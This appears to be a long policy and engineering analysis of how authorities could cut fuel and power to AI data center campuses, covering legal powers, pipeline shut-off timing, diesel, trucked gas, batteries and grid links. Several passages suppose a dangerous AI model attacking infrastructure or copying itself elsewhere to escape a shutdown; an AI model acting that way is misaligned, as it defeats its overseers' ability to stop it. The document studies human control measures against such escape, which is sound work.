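The best argument against a cutoff is that it isn't an allocation. Allocating gas means deciding who gets it, but the government would be taking gas away from the campus without needing it anywhere else. The department's rules support this argument, because they reserve allocation for cases where there isn't enough of something for national defense, or where giving defense orders priority would cause severe disruption. The government could try to meet this objection by sending the campus's gas to a power plant that serves a military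 base, but that would help only if the plant needed the gas and couldn't get it otherwise.

Congress has also been wary of using the Defense Production Act to control fuel. When it designated energy a strategic and critical material in 1980, it specified that this gave the President no new authority to allocate natural gas or other fuels. The provision isn't decisive, because it left existing authority in place. But Congress had passed three detailed emergency fuel laws two years earlier, each with its own findings and time limits. A court might doubt that the President could bypass all of them by justifying the same cutoff as national defense. It could also cite the Supreme Court's 2021 decision on the federal eviction moratorium, which rejected a similarly ambitious use of an old statute.

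The government's case would be strongest if the model were attacking military systems or critical infrastructure and the order lasted only as long as the attack. It would be weak against a campus whose operator had only broken a safety rule. Even in the strongest case the law is uncertain, but the President could issue the order quickly, and the pipeline company would have good legal reasons to obey it while the courts decided.

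Claiming a general emergency power without a suitable statute would be riskier still for the President. In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down President Harry Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War, partly because Congress had provided other ways to handle the labor dispute. A President who closed a pipeline when there was no gas shortage would face the same objection, since Congress has repeatedly decided when the government can take someone's gas.

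### Orders to run backup generators

In July 2026 the federal government used emergency powers over data centers' electricity for nearly the opposite purpose. During a heat wave, Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026). It let PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., direct data centers and other large customers to run their backup generators. PJM could do this as a last resort, before or while cutting off ordinary customers.

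The order, which ran until July 7, extended one that had taken effect on June 30. PJM had nearly needed the generators on the evening of July 2. Hospitals, emergency call centers, water plants and gas pipeline facilities were exempt. The Department of Energy issued more orders of this kind later that summer, including one covering 17 states from late July. In *Energy Secretary Secures Grid Across 17 States Amid Period of Hot Weather* (2026), the department estimated that the country had over 35 GW of unused backup generation.

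A data center that followed such an order would keep its computers running while drawing less power from the grid and burning more of its own fuel. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*, updated in October 2026, counts seven summer orders that covered backup generators but reports that it is unclear how much the generators ran.

The orders rest on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which covers electricity rather than gas. In an emergency, the department can require temporary connections and the generation, delivery or transmission of electricity. The emergency can come from a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of power, generating equipment or fuel, or "other causes". Unlike the 1978 gas laws, section 202(c) doesn't depend on a fuel shortage, and "other causes" might cover a model attacking the grid.

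The department's authority to turn generators off under section 202(c) is less clear. The Congressional Research Service describes the power as broad enough for almost any temporary change to the electricity system, but found no order since 2000 that made particular generators cut their output. In September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington read the power more narrowly. It struck down an order that had kept a Michigan coal plant from retiring, and limited the department to grid risks that need its immediate response.

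A model attacking power plants could easily pose such a risk, and the department might then order a utility to disconnect the campus. An order to shut down an off-grid campus's own gas turbines would be harder to defend, because turning them off wouldn't give the grid any more power. The department would have to show that stopping the computers was itself necessary to protect the grid.

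## Carrying out a shut-off and how long the turbines keep running

When a pipeline company receives a valid order to stop a campus's gas, how quickly the turbines stop depends heavily on which valve it closes. If it closes the valve where the lateral leaves the main line, the turbines can keep burning the gas left in miles of pipe. If it closes the valve at the delivery point beside the campus, the turbines have only the gas in the plant's own piping, which may last less than a minute.

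### From the order to a closed valve

The company would first confirm that the order is real, for example by calling the agency or court on a number it already has. Its lawyers would check that the order names the right company and delivery point, and that it states when the cut begins and who can lift it. A local utility also has to follow its state's rules on ending service. The Colorado Code of Regulations' *Discontinuance of Service*, for example, lets gas utilities cut off a customer on only eight grounds, one of which is an order from "any appropriate governmental authority".

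The order then goes to the control room. Controllers run a pipeline by sending commands through a remote monitoring system or by directing field crews, as PHMSA explained in its 2009 rule on control rooms. According to Pipeline & Gas Journal's *New Control Room Management Regulations Require Structured Management Approach* (2010), companies must test their plan for communicating during manual operation every year. This practice would help if a hostile model had forced a company to take its remote controls offline.

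The company also has to tell the plant and any other customers that the cut might affect. Pipelines already publish similar notices. Natural Gas Pipeline Company of America's *Natural Gas Pipeline Notice 46795* (2026) describes a flow order that the company announced on January 20 for 9 a.m. on January 22, and gives the affected zone, the reasons and the tariff section that allowed it. A shut-off notice could contain the same information, though two days' warning would be far too long in an AI emergency. The notice should also reach someone who can act on it. Southern Star's *FERC Gas Tariff* (2011) lets that pipeline send flow orders to the operator of a delivery point only if the operator actually controls the point.

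Next, the company reduces the campus's scheduled deliveries to zero. Normally, according to the pipeline trade group INGAA, a customer requests a quantity of gas, and the operators on both sides of the delivery point must agree on how much will flow. The pipeline company can refuse to agree to any flow. FERC (2015) added a third period during the day when customers can revise their requests. In all three periods, another customer can't displace firm service that the pipeline has already scheduled, according to FERC (2020). That rule settles competition between customers, so it shouldn't protect a campus from a binding order.

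The plant can keep burning gas it hasn't scheduled until someone closes a valve, so in an emergency the company would close the valve first and correct the schedule afterward. The company would also have to get the campus's supplier to stop putting gas into the main line, where it would otherwise build up.

Federal rules in eCFR give the company three ways to secure the shut-off: locking the closed valve, installing a fitting that blocks the flow, or disconnecting the customer's piping and sealing the open ends. PHMSA (2018) told Alabama's pipeline regulator that any one of these is enough, as long as the company follows its own procedures. A lock is the quickest to apply and to reverse.

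The rules set no deadline for closing a valve to cut off a customer. The nearest benchmark is for some newer transmission lines with manually operated valves, where crews must be able to close the valves within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture and must practice this every year. At least once a year, companies must also inspect and partly operate any transmission valve they might need in an emergency, so the valve will probably work.

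Finally, the company confirms that the flow has stopped. The campus's meter should read zero, and the pressure should fall on the plant's side of the valve but hold steady on the other. The company can also compare the gas entering and leaving the pipeline with the change in the amount stored in it. *How Gas Pipeline Operating Imbalances can be Improved* (Pashnina and Barley, 2025) notes that a large mismatch may point to a leak, a faulty meter or a mistake in calculating the stored gas. If gas kept disappearing from the lateral while the campus's meter read zero, the company would need to find out where it was going.

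### How long the gas in the lateral lasts

The gas held under pressure inside a pipeline is its line pack. If the company closes the lateral at the main line, the plant can use the line pack until the pressure falls below what its turbines need. Take a lateral that is ten miles long and 12 inches wide on the inside, at 700 pounds per square inch (psi), feeding turbines that need at least 350 psi:

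1. The pipe has a cross-section of 0.785 square feet and a length of 52,800 feet, so its volume is about 41,500 cubic feet.
2. At 700 psi above atmospheric pressure, the simple gas law predicts that the pipe holds 48.6 times its volume in gas at normal pressure. Natural gas packs more tightly than that, so engineers divide by a compressibility factor, here about 0.89. The result is 54.6 times the volume, or about 2.27 million cubic feet.
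3. At 350 psi, with a factor of about 0.945, the pipe holds about 1.09 million cubic feet.
4. The difference is about 1.18 million cubic feet, or roughly 1,200 MMBtu.

A gigawatt of simple-cycle turbines burns about 158 MMBtu a minute, so the line pack (the gas still in the pipeline) would last about 8 minutes. A 360 MW plant burns 57 MMBtu a minute and could run on the same gas for about 21 minutes.

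National Gas, which runs Britain's gas transmission network, calculates line pack in much the same way, using pressures measured at both ends of each pipe section. A company preparing for a shut-off could do this with its own readings.

Doubling the length of the lateral doubles the line pack, but doubling the diameter quadruples it. The turbines' minimum pressure also matters a lot:

| Change to the example | Usable gas (MMBtu) | Time at 360 MW | Time at 1 GW |
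|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 21 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Lateral is 20 miles long | 2,400 | 42 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Pipe is 16 inches wide | 2,130 | 37 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Turbines need 500 psi | 700 | 12 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Turbines can run at 170 psi | 1,770 | 31 minutes | 11 minutes |

Turbines adapted from aircraft engines tend to need high gas pressure, while Solar Turbines' *Taurus Group 60 User Manual* gives a minimum of only 170 psi for a small industrial turbine. A plant with its own compressors could keep drawing gas from the lateral at a lower pressure than its turbines alone could.

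These times are slightly too long, because a lateral in use has less pressure at the plant than at the main line. If the pressure is 700 psi at the main line and 600 psi at the plant, the formula in Technical Toolboxes' *Pack in Pipeline* gives an average of about 651 psi, which cuts the 21 minutes to about 18. The gigawatt figure is also somewhat artificial, because a 12-inch line of that length probably couldn't carry enough gas for a gigawatt, so a plant that size would have a wider pipe.

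A wider pipe doesn't necessarily give the plant more time, because it usually feeds a bigger plant. Energy Transfer is building a 13.2-mile, 36-inch lateral in Louisiana that will carry a billion cubic feet of gas a day to power plants serving the grid (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026, *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, SemiAnalysis). With the same fall in pressure, the lateral's line pack would last about 20 minutes at full flow.

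Low-pressure lines hold much less gas. The New Mexico Oil Conservation Division's *Gas Vol* (2021) calculates that a 4.8-mile, 10-inch line at 100 psi holds about 117,000 cubic feet. Even if a 360 MW plant could use all of that gas, it would run for only about two minutes.

If the company closes the delivery point instead, the gas in the lateral can't reach the campus. A thousand feet of 12-inch pipe inside the plant would hold about 23 MMBtu of usable gas, enough to run 360 MW for 24 seconds.

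### What happens as the fuel pressure falls

A turbine's control system reacts before the gas runs out. *When fuel-gas pressure falls, check transfer logic before buying compression*, consultant Luke Williams's account of a plant in the Northeast, describes how one older GE turbine responds. As the supply pressure drops, the fuel valves open wider to keep enough gas flowing. Once the main control valve is fully open, output starts to fall. If the pressure keeps dropping, the flame goes out and the turbine trips, or shuts down automatically.

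The turbine in Williams's account could also burn liquid fuel. Its controls were set to start switching to it when gas pressure fell to 265 psi, and the switch took about 21 seconds at full load. The plant had never switched fuels in an emergency, but the switch worked when engineers lowered the setting to 220 psi and tested it. A campus with similar turbines and a full diesel tank could therefore keep generating power after its gas was cut off.

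Even similar turbines can trip at different gas pressures. Manufacturers sell upgrades, such as GE Vernova's *Sliding Fuel Pressure Control*, that help turbines tolerate low or fluctuating pressure. Officials would need the plant's actual settings for a precise estimate, which the campus might not want to share.

An off-grid plant could fail before its line pack runs out. When one turbine trips, the others must take over its load, so they burn more gas and the pressure at the plant falls faster. If they can't keep up, they may trip too. NAES, a company that operates power plants, warns that an off-grid system is most at risk during transitions, such as when a generator trips while demand is rising. A campus could avoid a collapse by quickly switching off some of its computers, which would also make the remaining gas last longer.

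When the turbines fail, batteries take over. According to Power Magazine, most data center backup batteries last only a few minutes, long enough to start diesel generators. Batteries that smooth out swings in a campus's demand can be much larger. Holbrook and colleagues report that xAI installed 150 MW of them at Colossus 1, where demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which wears out turbine shafts.

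When the batteries run out, the computers stop. Users lose access to any model running there, and a training run loses everything since its last saved checkpoint. An operator that saves every hour loses 30 minutes of work on average. Introl, which sells data center services, warns in *Backup Power Strategy for AI* that a brief power cut can erase hours of progress.

### Announced and sudden stops

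If the campus knows the cut is coming, it can save its training runs, move users to other data centers and shut down the turbines one at a time. This makes restarting easier and puts less stress on the equipment, especially solid oxide fuel cells, which can crack if they cool too quickly.

Holbrook and colleagues write that, according to ERCOT, two arrangements between data centers and existing Texas power plants require the data centers to reduce demand or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of an instruction. A campus that had practiced could probably save its work and shut down in an orderly way in about the same time.

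In a permit dispute, there is little reason to give less notice than that. The operator may ask a judge to block the cut, but a judge should probably review it anyway. Notice is much riskier with a dangerous model, because the operator could use the time to copy the model to another data center. The model could also copy itself if it controlled enough of the campus's systems. A faster stop is then worth losing a few hours of training progress. The pipeline company should still call the plant's control room as it closes the valve, so that workers know why the pressure is falling and don't try to restart equipment unsafely.

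Officials could also leave the campus enough gas for cooling, lighting and fire protection. At Abilene, 5% of the current plant's capacity is 18 MW, which needs about 171 MMBtu of gas an hour. But 18 MW can also run thousands of AI processors, so someone would have to check what the campus was using the power for.

A sudden stop would be expensive, but it probably wouldn't ruin a campus. Axios reported that the Abilene campus went offline for days at a time because of problems with its power and cooling equipment, and its developers have kept building.

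### How a shut-off can go wrong

Closing a shared lateral at the main line does the most damage if the lateral also feeds a local utility, because crews may have to visit each home to relight appliances before service can resume. The company should therefore first list every delivery point on the lateral, then close only those that serve the campus.

A campus may also have another source of gas. Holbrook and colleagues explain that some sites need independent gas feeds to survive a failure. If the order covers only one delivery point, the plant may take more gas through the other, so the order should cover every connection to the site.

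The company that runs the last stretch of pipe may be the campus's own partner. Crusoe, which is developing the Abilene campus, filed for the 16-inch line to its power plant. Crusoe would lose money by closing that line, so it would be safer to order the independent company that feeds it to shut off the gas, and to measure the flow where that company's gas enters the line. The turbines could keep running on the gas left in Crusoe's line for about 37 minutes if the line were ten miles long.

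The campus may also switch to the grid. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of a 1,000 MW data center with its own plant and permission to import 250 MW. If the plant stopped, the data center could keep running on 250 MW from the grid, but it would have to replace the other 750 MW or cut its demand by that amount. With permission to import 1,000 MW, it might not have to stop anything.

A sudden switch to grid power could also endanger the grid. In July 2026, data centers in Ashburn, Virginia, went to backup power after a transmission fault, and demand on the grid fell by more than 3 GW almost instantly, according to pv magazine's *Flexing their intelligence* (2026). Cutting off a campus's gas could do the opposite, adding hundreds of megawatts of demand with little warning. The government would need to arrange for the electric utility to disconnect the campus or limit its power before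 the pipeline company closed the valve.

Officials could recognize each of these problems by comparing gas, emissions and power data:

| Problem | Gas flow | Turbine emissions | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other customers lose gas | Their meters fall along with the campus's | Any other plants on the lateral also stop | Other sites may lose power |
| A second feed stays open | One campus meter reads zero while the other rises | Continue | The campus's generators keep running |
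| A partner doesn't close its line | The upstream meter still records gas leaving | Continue | The campus's generators keep running |
| The campus switches to the grid | Zero | Stop | The utility's meter rises |

Emissions with no gas flow at any meter would suggest that the plant was burning a fuel that hadn't come through the pipe.

### Checking compliance and restarting

Once the gas is off, officials could ask the pipeline company for hourly meter readings and the electric utility for how much power the campus is drawing. Emissions reports may arrive too late to help, since even xAI's reports to Mississippi are due only every two weeks. Thermal images like the NAACP's from Southaven would be quicker.

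Outsiders will also soon be able to check some of the pipeline data. FERC's *Standards for Business Practices of Interstate Natural Gas Pipelines* (2026) requires interstate pipelines to post, by January 1, 2027, the scheduled gas quantities for power plants directly connected to them. A scheduled quantity of zero would be evidence of a shut-off, but it wouldn't prove that no gas was flowing. The rule doesn't cover intrastate pipelines, and a campus at the end of a private line might not count as directly connected.

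The order should state who can authorize turning the gas back on and what the campus must do first. Until then, the pipeline company would keep the valve locked and give the key only to authorized staff. If someone else restored the gas, the company might have grounds to cut it off again. Colorado's rule, for example, allows this when a customer's service is restored without the utility's involvement before the original problem has been solved.

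How the company secures the cut affects how soon it can restore gas service. Federal rules require it to test a disconnected service line before reconnecting it, while a locked valve avoids that step. A lock therefore makes sense for an order that a court might overturn within days, and physical disconnection is better suited to a cut that will last for months.

To restart, the company would confirm with the authority that issued the order that it had been lifted, schedule deliveries again, and clear the pipe of any air, which could form an explosive mixture with the gas. It would then refill the lateral gradually, which in the 12-inch example takes about 1,200 MMBtu of gas if the pressure has fallen to 350 psi. An off-grid plant also needs power from batteries or a small generator to start its first turbine. If officials weren't yet sure the campus was safe, they could allow only enough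 gas for a few turbines and watch the meters before allowing more.

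## Fuel and power that do not come through the pipe

A campus that loses its pipeline gas may still have diesel in tanks, gas on trucks, charged batteries or a grid connection, and the pipeline company controls none of them. This table compares what it would take to replace the gas for 1 GW of simple-cycle turbines:

| Substitute | Needed to run 1 GW for a day | How long one example lasts at 1 GW |
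|---|---|---|
| Diesel | 1.7 million gallons, or about 210 tanker trucks | A 40,000-barrel tank: 24 hours |
| Liquefied gas | 2.8 million gallons, or about 275 tanker trucks | A 100,000-gallon tank: 52 minutes |
| Compressed gas | 360 to 500 large trailers | One trailer: 3 to 4 minutes |
| Batteries | 24,000 MWh | 720 Tesla Megapacks: 2.8 hours |
| Grid power | A 1 GW connection | No fixed limit |

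At the same heat rate as before, generating one gigawatt takes 9,500 MMBtu an hour. A gallon of diesel holds about 137,000 Btu, so the turbines would burn about 69,000 gallons an hour.

Supplying a full gigawatt from stored or trucked fuel is very hard. But an operator that turned off 90% of its computers could make the same fuel last ten times as long, so small fuel reserves matter more than the table suggests.

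### Diesel at Abilene

Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station* lists diesel as a second fuel for the whole 360 MW plant at the Stargate campus in Abilene. Records at the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) show that at most half of the turbines could burn diesel.

The plant has five Titan 350 turbines from Solar Turbines and five LM2500 turbines from GE. In the developer's first application, which TCEQ (2025) circulated that January, the fuel codes appear to mean gas only for the Titans and gas with fuel oil for the LM2500s. TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* describes a later application to burn diesel in the five LM2500s for up to 200 hours each in any 12 months. These turbines produce 34.1 MW each, or 170.5 MW together, which is 47% of the plant's capacity. TCEQ was still reviewing the application when it published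 the summary.

The campus plans to store diesel on site, and a draft of TCEQ's *Federal Operating Permit* lists a 40,000-barrel (1.68-million-gallon) tank. The five LM2500s would burn about 11,800 gallons an hour at full output, so a full tank would last them about six days. The operator could also run them one at a time, since the 200-hour limit applies to each turbine separately. That would provide 34 MW for up to 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, although the tank would need refilling after a month.

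The draft permit also lists 62 diesel emergency generators, up from 18 in the first application, with a combined rating of about 170 MW. If TCEQ approved diesel for the turbines, the campus could make about 340 MW without gas, nearly as much as the gas plant makes now. The large tank could fuel all of this for about three days, assuming the generators can draw from it. Each generator also seems to have its own smaller tank.

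Crusoe, the developer, has applied to add generation. TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary* of that application doesn't name a fuel, but Global Energy Monitor lists 1,398 MW of gas turbines and 190.9 MW of diesel backup.

### Diesel at the other campuses

The Shackelford County campus couldn't switch to diesel in this way. VoltaGrid, which is building its power plant, plans to use gas engines. According to TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary* of VoltaGrid's application, the diesel generators there are only for restarting the first engine after a blackout. Project Jupiter's developers replaced their planned diesel generators with fuel cells, which can't run on diesel either.

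It's less clear what xAI has. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* lists no diesel generators or fuel tanks in Memphis or Southaven, but Cleanview relies partly on satellite images, which could miss them. GE also sells a dual-fuel version of the TM2500, one of the turbine models at Southaven.

### Whether anyone could stop the diesel

The emergency generators could probably run for weeks before air regulators could stop them. Federal rules don't limit how long such engines can run during an emergency, which includes the loss of a site's normal power source, even if the site makes its own power. A Texas rule limits standby engines to 10% of the main equipment's normal hours. For a plant that runs all year, that is 876 hours, or more than five weeks.

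Texas regulators have allowed data centers to use more than 2,100 backup diesel generators since 2024, according to an investigation by the news organization Floodlight that KEYT published.

The 200-hour limit on the Abilene turbines is tighter, but it would still give the operator more than a week. A regulator that wanted to act sooner would need an emergency order based on dangerous emissions. The President's power to ban gas and petroleum together would cover diesel turbines, but only during a national energy shortage.

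It would be more practical to include diesel in the original shut-off order. A court or governor with authority over the operator could forbid it to start the generators and tell fuel suppliers not to refill the tanks. At full output, the five Abilene turbines would need about 35 tanker trucks of diesel a day, so police could easily see whether deliveries had stopped. But an order to suppliers wouldn't affect diesel already on the site, so either the operator would have to obey the order not to start the generators, or officials would have to go in and secure them.

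### Liquefied gas in tanks

Natural gas turns into a liquid at about −260°F and then takes up roughly 1/600 of the space. A site can store this liquefied natural gas (LNG) in insulated tanks and warm it back into gas when it needs fuel. Unlike diesel, it works in gas-only turbines and spark-ignition engines, and fuel cells can use it too.

A gallon of LNG contains about 83,000 Btu, so 1 GW of simple-cycle turbines would use about 114,000 gallons an hour. A typical LNG truck carries about 10,000 gallons, enough to run those turbines for just over five minutes. A 100,000-gallon tank would run Abilene's 360 MW plant for about two and a half hours.

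Some gas utilities have much larger LNG tanks for the coldest days of winter. A tank holding the equivalent of a billion cubic feet of gas could run 1 GW for more than four days. But a tank that size takes years to plan and build, so officials would know about it long before an emergency. The Abilene draft permit lists diesel tanks but no LNG tanks, and the summary of VoltaGrid's application doesn't mention LNG.

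In Texas, the Railroad Commission licenses companies that sell or haul LNG and compressed gas, and regulates the equipment that stores these fuels. Its staff can have a container emptied or disconnected immediately, but only if the equipment itself is dangerous, as with the pipeline safety powers.

### Compressed gas by truck

On October 8, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the cloud company Oracle had been using trucked gas to keep several data centers on schedule. The gas industry calls this a virtual pipeline. A company takes gas from a pipeline, compresses it into a trailer and drives it to the site, where equipment lowers the pressure and feeds the gas to the generators.

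Trucked gas kept an Oracle data center near Salt Lake City running for more than a year while it waited for its pipeline, according to the website Freedom Bunker's account of the Bloomberg report. Certarus delivered the gas. VoltaGrid has supplied trucked gas for early work at the Shackelford County campus.

Project Jupiter may also receive gas by truck. State regulators in New Mexico rejected the planned route of its pipeline, and Energy Transfer now expects to finish the line in 2027 rather than the summer of 2026. Gentin (2026), in *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter*, reported that Oracle might use trucks until then.

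Trucks can't easily fuel a whole campus. Ellie Holbrook of SemiAnalysis told Bloomberg that one large trailer would supply 100 MW at Project Jupiter for about 40 minutes. That works out to about 36 trailers a day for 100 MW, 360 for 1 GW and 880 for the campus's full 2.45 GW.

These numbers may be too low for a campus with turbines. If Holbrook assumed that Project Jupiter's fuel cells need about 6,800 Btu per kilowatt-hour, her trailer holds about 450 MMBtu. 100 MW of simple-cycle turbines would burn that in 29 minutes, so a 1 GW campus would need about 500 trailers a day, or one every three minutes.

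Known contracts are much smaller than a gigawatt. Data Center Post describes a 60 MW data center that uses gas from Certarus, which is also adding a supply hub in Utah. In April 2026 Certarus announced a contract worth more than $300 million to fuel 135 MW at another data center, according to BriefGlance's *Mobile Energy Powers Data Centers as Grid Falters* (2026), which draws heavily on the company's announcement. At Holbrook's rate, fueling 135 MW would take about 49 trailers a day.

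Cost probably wouldn't stop an operator from trucking in gas. Stan (2026) notes in *Oracle moves gas by trucks to keep its AI data centres* that trucked gas costs about four times as much as gas at a major pipeline hub. If the hub price were $4 per MMBtu, trucked fuel for 100 MW of simple-cycle turbines would cost about $365,000 a day. At the price Microsoft agreed to pay Nebius, 100 MW of computing brings in about $3.2 million a day.

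The bigger obstacle after a sudden cut would be time. The operator would need trailers, drivers, a compression station with spare capacity, and equipment to unload the gas at the campus. A campus that had never used trucked gas might need weeks to arrange this. One that had relied on trucks before its pipeline opened, as the Shackelford County campus did, might still have the equipment and a supplier ready. Officials should find out before a cut whether the campus has ever used trucked gas.

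### Powers over fuel deliveries by road

Federal law treats natural gas and diesel as hazardous cargo, and PHMSA writes the safety rules for moving them. Under 49 U.S.C. 5121, the Transportation Department, which includes PHMSA, can ban or restrict shipments and order vehicles out of service without notice or a hearing. As with an emergency order on pipelines, the department must find an imminent hazard and can do only what is needed to end it. A similar 30-day limit applies once a company petitions for review.

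The department has used this power quickly. In October 2016, after Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 phones had caught fire, it announced a ban on carrying them on aircraft, which took effect the next day. But the phones themselves were dangerous, and an imminent hazard under this law must be a condition relating to hazardous material. The government could argue that gas bound for a dangerous AI model meets that test, but the argument has the same weakness as it does for pipelines. The law protects people from cargo that burns, leaks or explodes, and the campus's gas would be no more likely to do so than anyone else's.

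The government would be more likely to find a real safety problem with trucks than with a new lateral. Hundreds of trailers a day might have to unload beside a running power plant, and federal rules limit most truck drivers to 11 hours of driving in a shift. Inspectors can take a truck with bad brakes or a leaking valve off the road, but the supplier could send another.

PHMSA also has some control over the trailers. Many of the largest use lightweight composite cylinders that don't meet standard federal designs, so companies need special permits from PHMSA to use them. PHMSA can suspend a permit immediately to prevent significant harm. But suspending one because of a customer's computers would be another pretext, and could also cut off factories, mines and hospitals that depend on trucked gas.

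A governor may have a simpler option, because the Texas Disaster Act lets the governor control who enters and leaves a disaster area and limit the transportation of combustibles. After declaring a disaster that covered the campus, the governor could have state police turn fuel trucks away at the gates. The word "combustibles" is more likely to cover a trailer of compressed gas than gas in a pipeline, because the trailer is much closer to the cans of gasoline that legislators probably had in mind. The governor would still have to justify declaring a disaster over an AI model.

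Ordering the suppliers to stop would also help. Only a few companies can deliver gas on this scale. A court that had forbidden the operator to run the computers could also bind a supplier that knowingly helped the operator disobey. A directive under the Defense Production Act could name the same companies, if the courts accepted that use of the act. The order should cover trucked gas and diesel from any supplier, since an operator that lost one hauler would call another.

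A pipeline company could cut off the compression station, which takes its gas from a pipeline, but the station might supply many customers besides the campus. Stopping deliveries at the campus gate wouldn't affect those customers.

### Batteries

Batteries need no deliveries, so officials can't stop them by cutting off a supplier. Officials can only wait for the batteries to run down, have the operator disconnect them, or enter the site and do it themselves.

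Batteries could keep xAI's Memphis data center running for hours after its gas is cut. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* reports that a satellite image from July 2026 shows 720 Tesla Megapacks, which are container-sized batteries. Each holds more than 3.9 MWh, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *SpaceX установила аккумуляторы Tesla Megapack на $250 млн на площадке будущего дата-центра* (2026). Fully charged, they would hold about 2,800 MWh in total, enough to supply 1 GW for two hours and 48 minutes.

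That assumes the 720 Megapacks can deliver a gigawatt. Cleanview estimates that 119 Megapacks at Colossus 1 provide about 120 MW, or roughly 1 MW each. At that rate, 720 could supply only about 730 MW, for just under four hours. But Cleanview also gives 324 MW for an earlier group of 168, or about 1.9 MW each, and at that rate 720 could supply the full gigawatt. Tesla has sold versions with different power ratings, so both figures could be right.

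The batteries might not be full when the gas stops. A battery that smooths out sudden changes in demand needs room to absorb power, so it usually operates partly charged. At half charge, the 720 Megapacks could supply 1 GW for about an hour and 24 minutes. If xAI turned off nine-tenths of its computers, the same charge would last about 14 hours.

These batteries change the timing of an emergency cut. The gas left in a lateral might run a large plant for 8 to 20 minutes, but the batteries could keep the computers on for hours. Closing the valve without warning would therefore leave hours to copy the model elsewhere. To stop this campus quickly, the government would also need to have its network connections cut or the batteries disconnected.

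Other campuses may soon have similar reserves. SpaceX has put Megapacks worth more than $250 million at the site of a planned off-grid data center near Brownsville, Texas, according to iXBT's description of photographs that a Tesla investor posted. SpaceX hasn't confirmed how many there are or what they cost.

### The Colossus 2 grid connection

Cleanview reports that Colossus 2 had no utility power in mid-2026. When the NAACP asked a judge in May to shut down the Southaven turbines, xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. A successful gas cut at that time would have stopped Colossus 2 once its batteries ran down, unless it had another fuel.

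TVA, the federally owned power company, announced around December 1 that it had connected Colossus 2 to its grid. Musk had said on November 30 that the connection would supply almost a gigawatt at 500,000 volts, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *马斯克宣布 SpaceX Colossus 2 数据中心接入美国最大公共电网，新增近 1 吉瓦供电*. A line at that voltage can carry a gigawatt, so his figure is physically plausible, but the voltage doesn't show how much power TVA has agreed to deliver. Skidmore reports that TVA had confirmed neither Musk's figure nor how much power was available immediately.

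The difference matters a great deal for a gas cut. In May 2025 Memphis's utility, MLGW, was studying grid supplies of between 260 MW and 1.1 GW for the campus. Skidmore puts the data center's capacity at more than 1.2 GW, and two more buildings would raise it to 1.7 GW. The share of the campus that could keep running without its turbines would depend on both numbers:

| Grid supply | Campus at 1.2 GW | Campus at 1.7 GW |
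|---|---|---|
| 260 MW, the lowest amount MLGW studied | 22% | 15% |
| 1,000 MW, slightly above Musk's claim | 83% | 59% |

Even at the low end, closing the gas valve would no longer stop Colossus 2. If Musk is right, it would barely slow the present campus. The grid could also recharge the batteries whenever the computers used less than the full supply.

The grid connection makes the campus easier to stop in one respect. Utilities can disconnect a large customer by opening a few switches, and a power line, unlike a gas pipeline, holds no leftover fuel for the campus to use after the cut. The President appoints TVA's board, so federal officials have more influence over this supply than over a private pipeline. They would still need legal grounds to end the service, and someone would have to coordinate the electric cut in Tennessee with the gas cut in Mississippi. If either came hours before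 the other, the campus could shift its computers to the remaining supply.

The grid connection may also affect the NAACP's lawsuit. If the computers could run on grid power, xAI would have a weaker argument that an injunction would shut down work important to national security. A court might then be more likely to stop the turbines, but doing so would have less effect on the computers.

SpaceX still plans to rely mainly on gas at Colossus 2 and add more grid power over time, according to documents that IT之家 cites. The government would therefore still need to cut off the gas, but it would have to cut off grid power as well.

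### Grid power at the other campuses

Cleanview estimates that Colossus 1 can draw 300 MW from the grid and about 198 MW from its 12 remaining gas turbines. Without gas, the campus would keep about three-fifths of that power. A 100 MW solar project under construction on the site would add some during the day.

Abilene may not need its gas turbines in normal conditions. Crusoe told Floodlight that they are only for backup, although the permit allows continuous use. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* quotes the company as saying that the campus draws mainly on the Texas grid, but suggests that the turbines might power training until the grid connection reaches full size. If the grid connection were large enough, closing the gas line would leave the computers running. To stop the campus, Texas would have to cut off grid power, gas and diesel, preferably at the same time.

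Project Jupiter would have less outside power. Oracle has proposed an agreement with the local utility, El Paso Electric, for power during late construction, testing and emergencies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Oracle Proposes Up To $55M In Annual Power Bill Credits*. Oracle expects to pay $10 million a year, which would buy an average of only 16 MW at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. But a backup connection can sit idle most of the year and deliver far more in an emergency, so officials would need the maximum demand in the contract to know how large the connection would be.

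### Training on a fraction of the power

A training run divides its work among thousands of processors, which exchange results after each step. If some of them lose power, the whole run usually stops. The operator can then reload the last checkpoint and restart on fewer processors, as long as the remaining processors have enough memory for the model.

The run would take longer, roughly in proportion to the lost computing. A run that needed 60 days on 1.2 GW would take about nine months on 260 MW. The operator could shorten the delay somewhat by slowing every processor rather than turning most of them off, because chips tend to use less energy per calculation at lower speeds. With 1 GW still available, the run might take only a week or two longer.

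In a dispute over permits or safety testing, making a training run take four or five times as long might be enough to make the operator negotiate. It would also give regulators time to examine the model before training finished. A government that wanted to slow training this way could cap the campus's total power and use gas and electricity meters to check compliance.

A partial cut is much less effective against a model that has already been trained, because running a model takes far less power than training it. Cleanview estimates that Colossus 2 has about 550,000 processors. At 1.2 GW, each uses about 2.2 kW, including cooling, so 100 MW of trucked gas could keep about 46,000 of them running. A single 34 MW turbine burning diesel at Abilene could run more than 15,000 similar processors.

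One copy of a large model may need only one rack of 72 processors, which would use about 160 kW. A 3 MW emergency generator could power 18 such racks. One large trailer of gas could power a rack for roughly two weeks. A load that small could be hard to tell apart from cooling and lighting on the campus's meters, so officials would need to inspect the data halls to be sure that no copy was still running.
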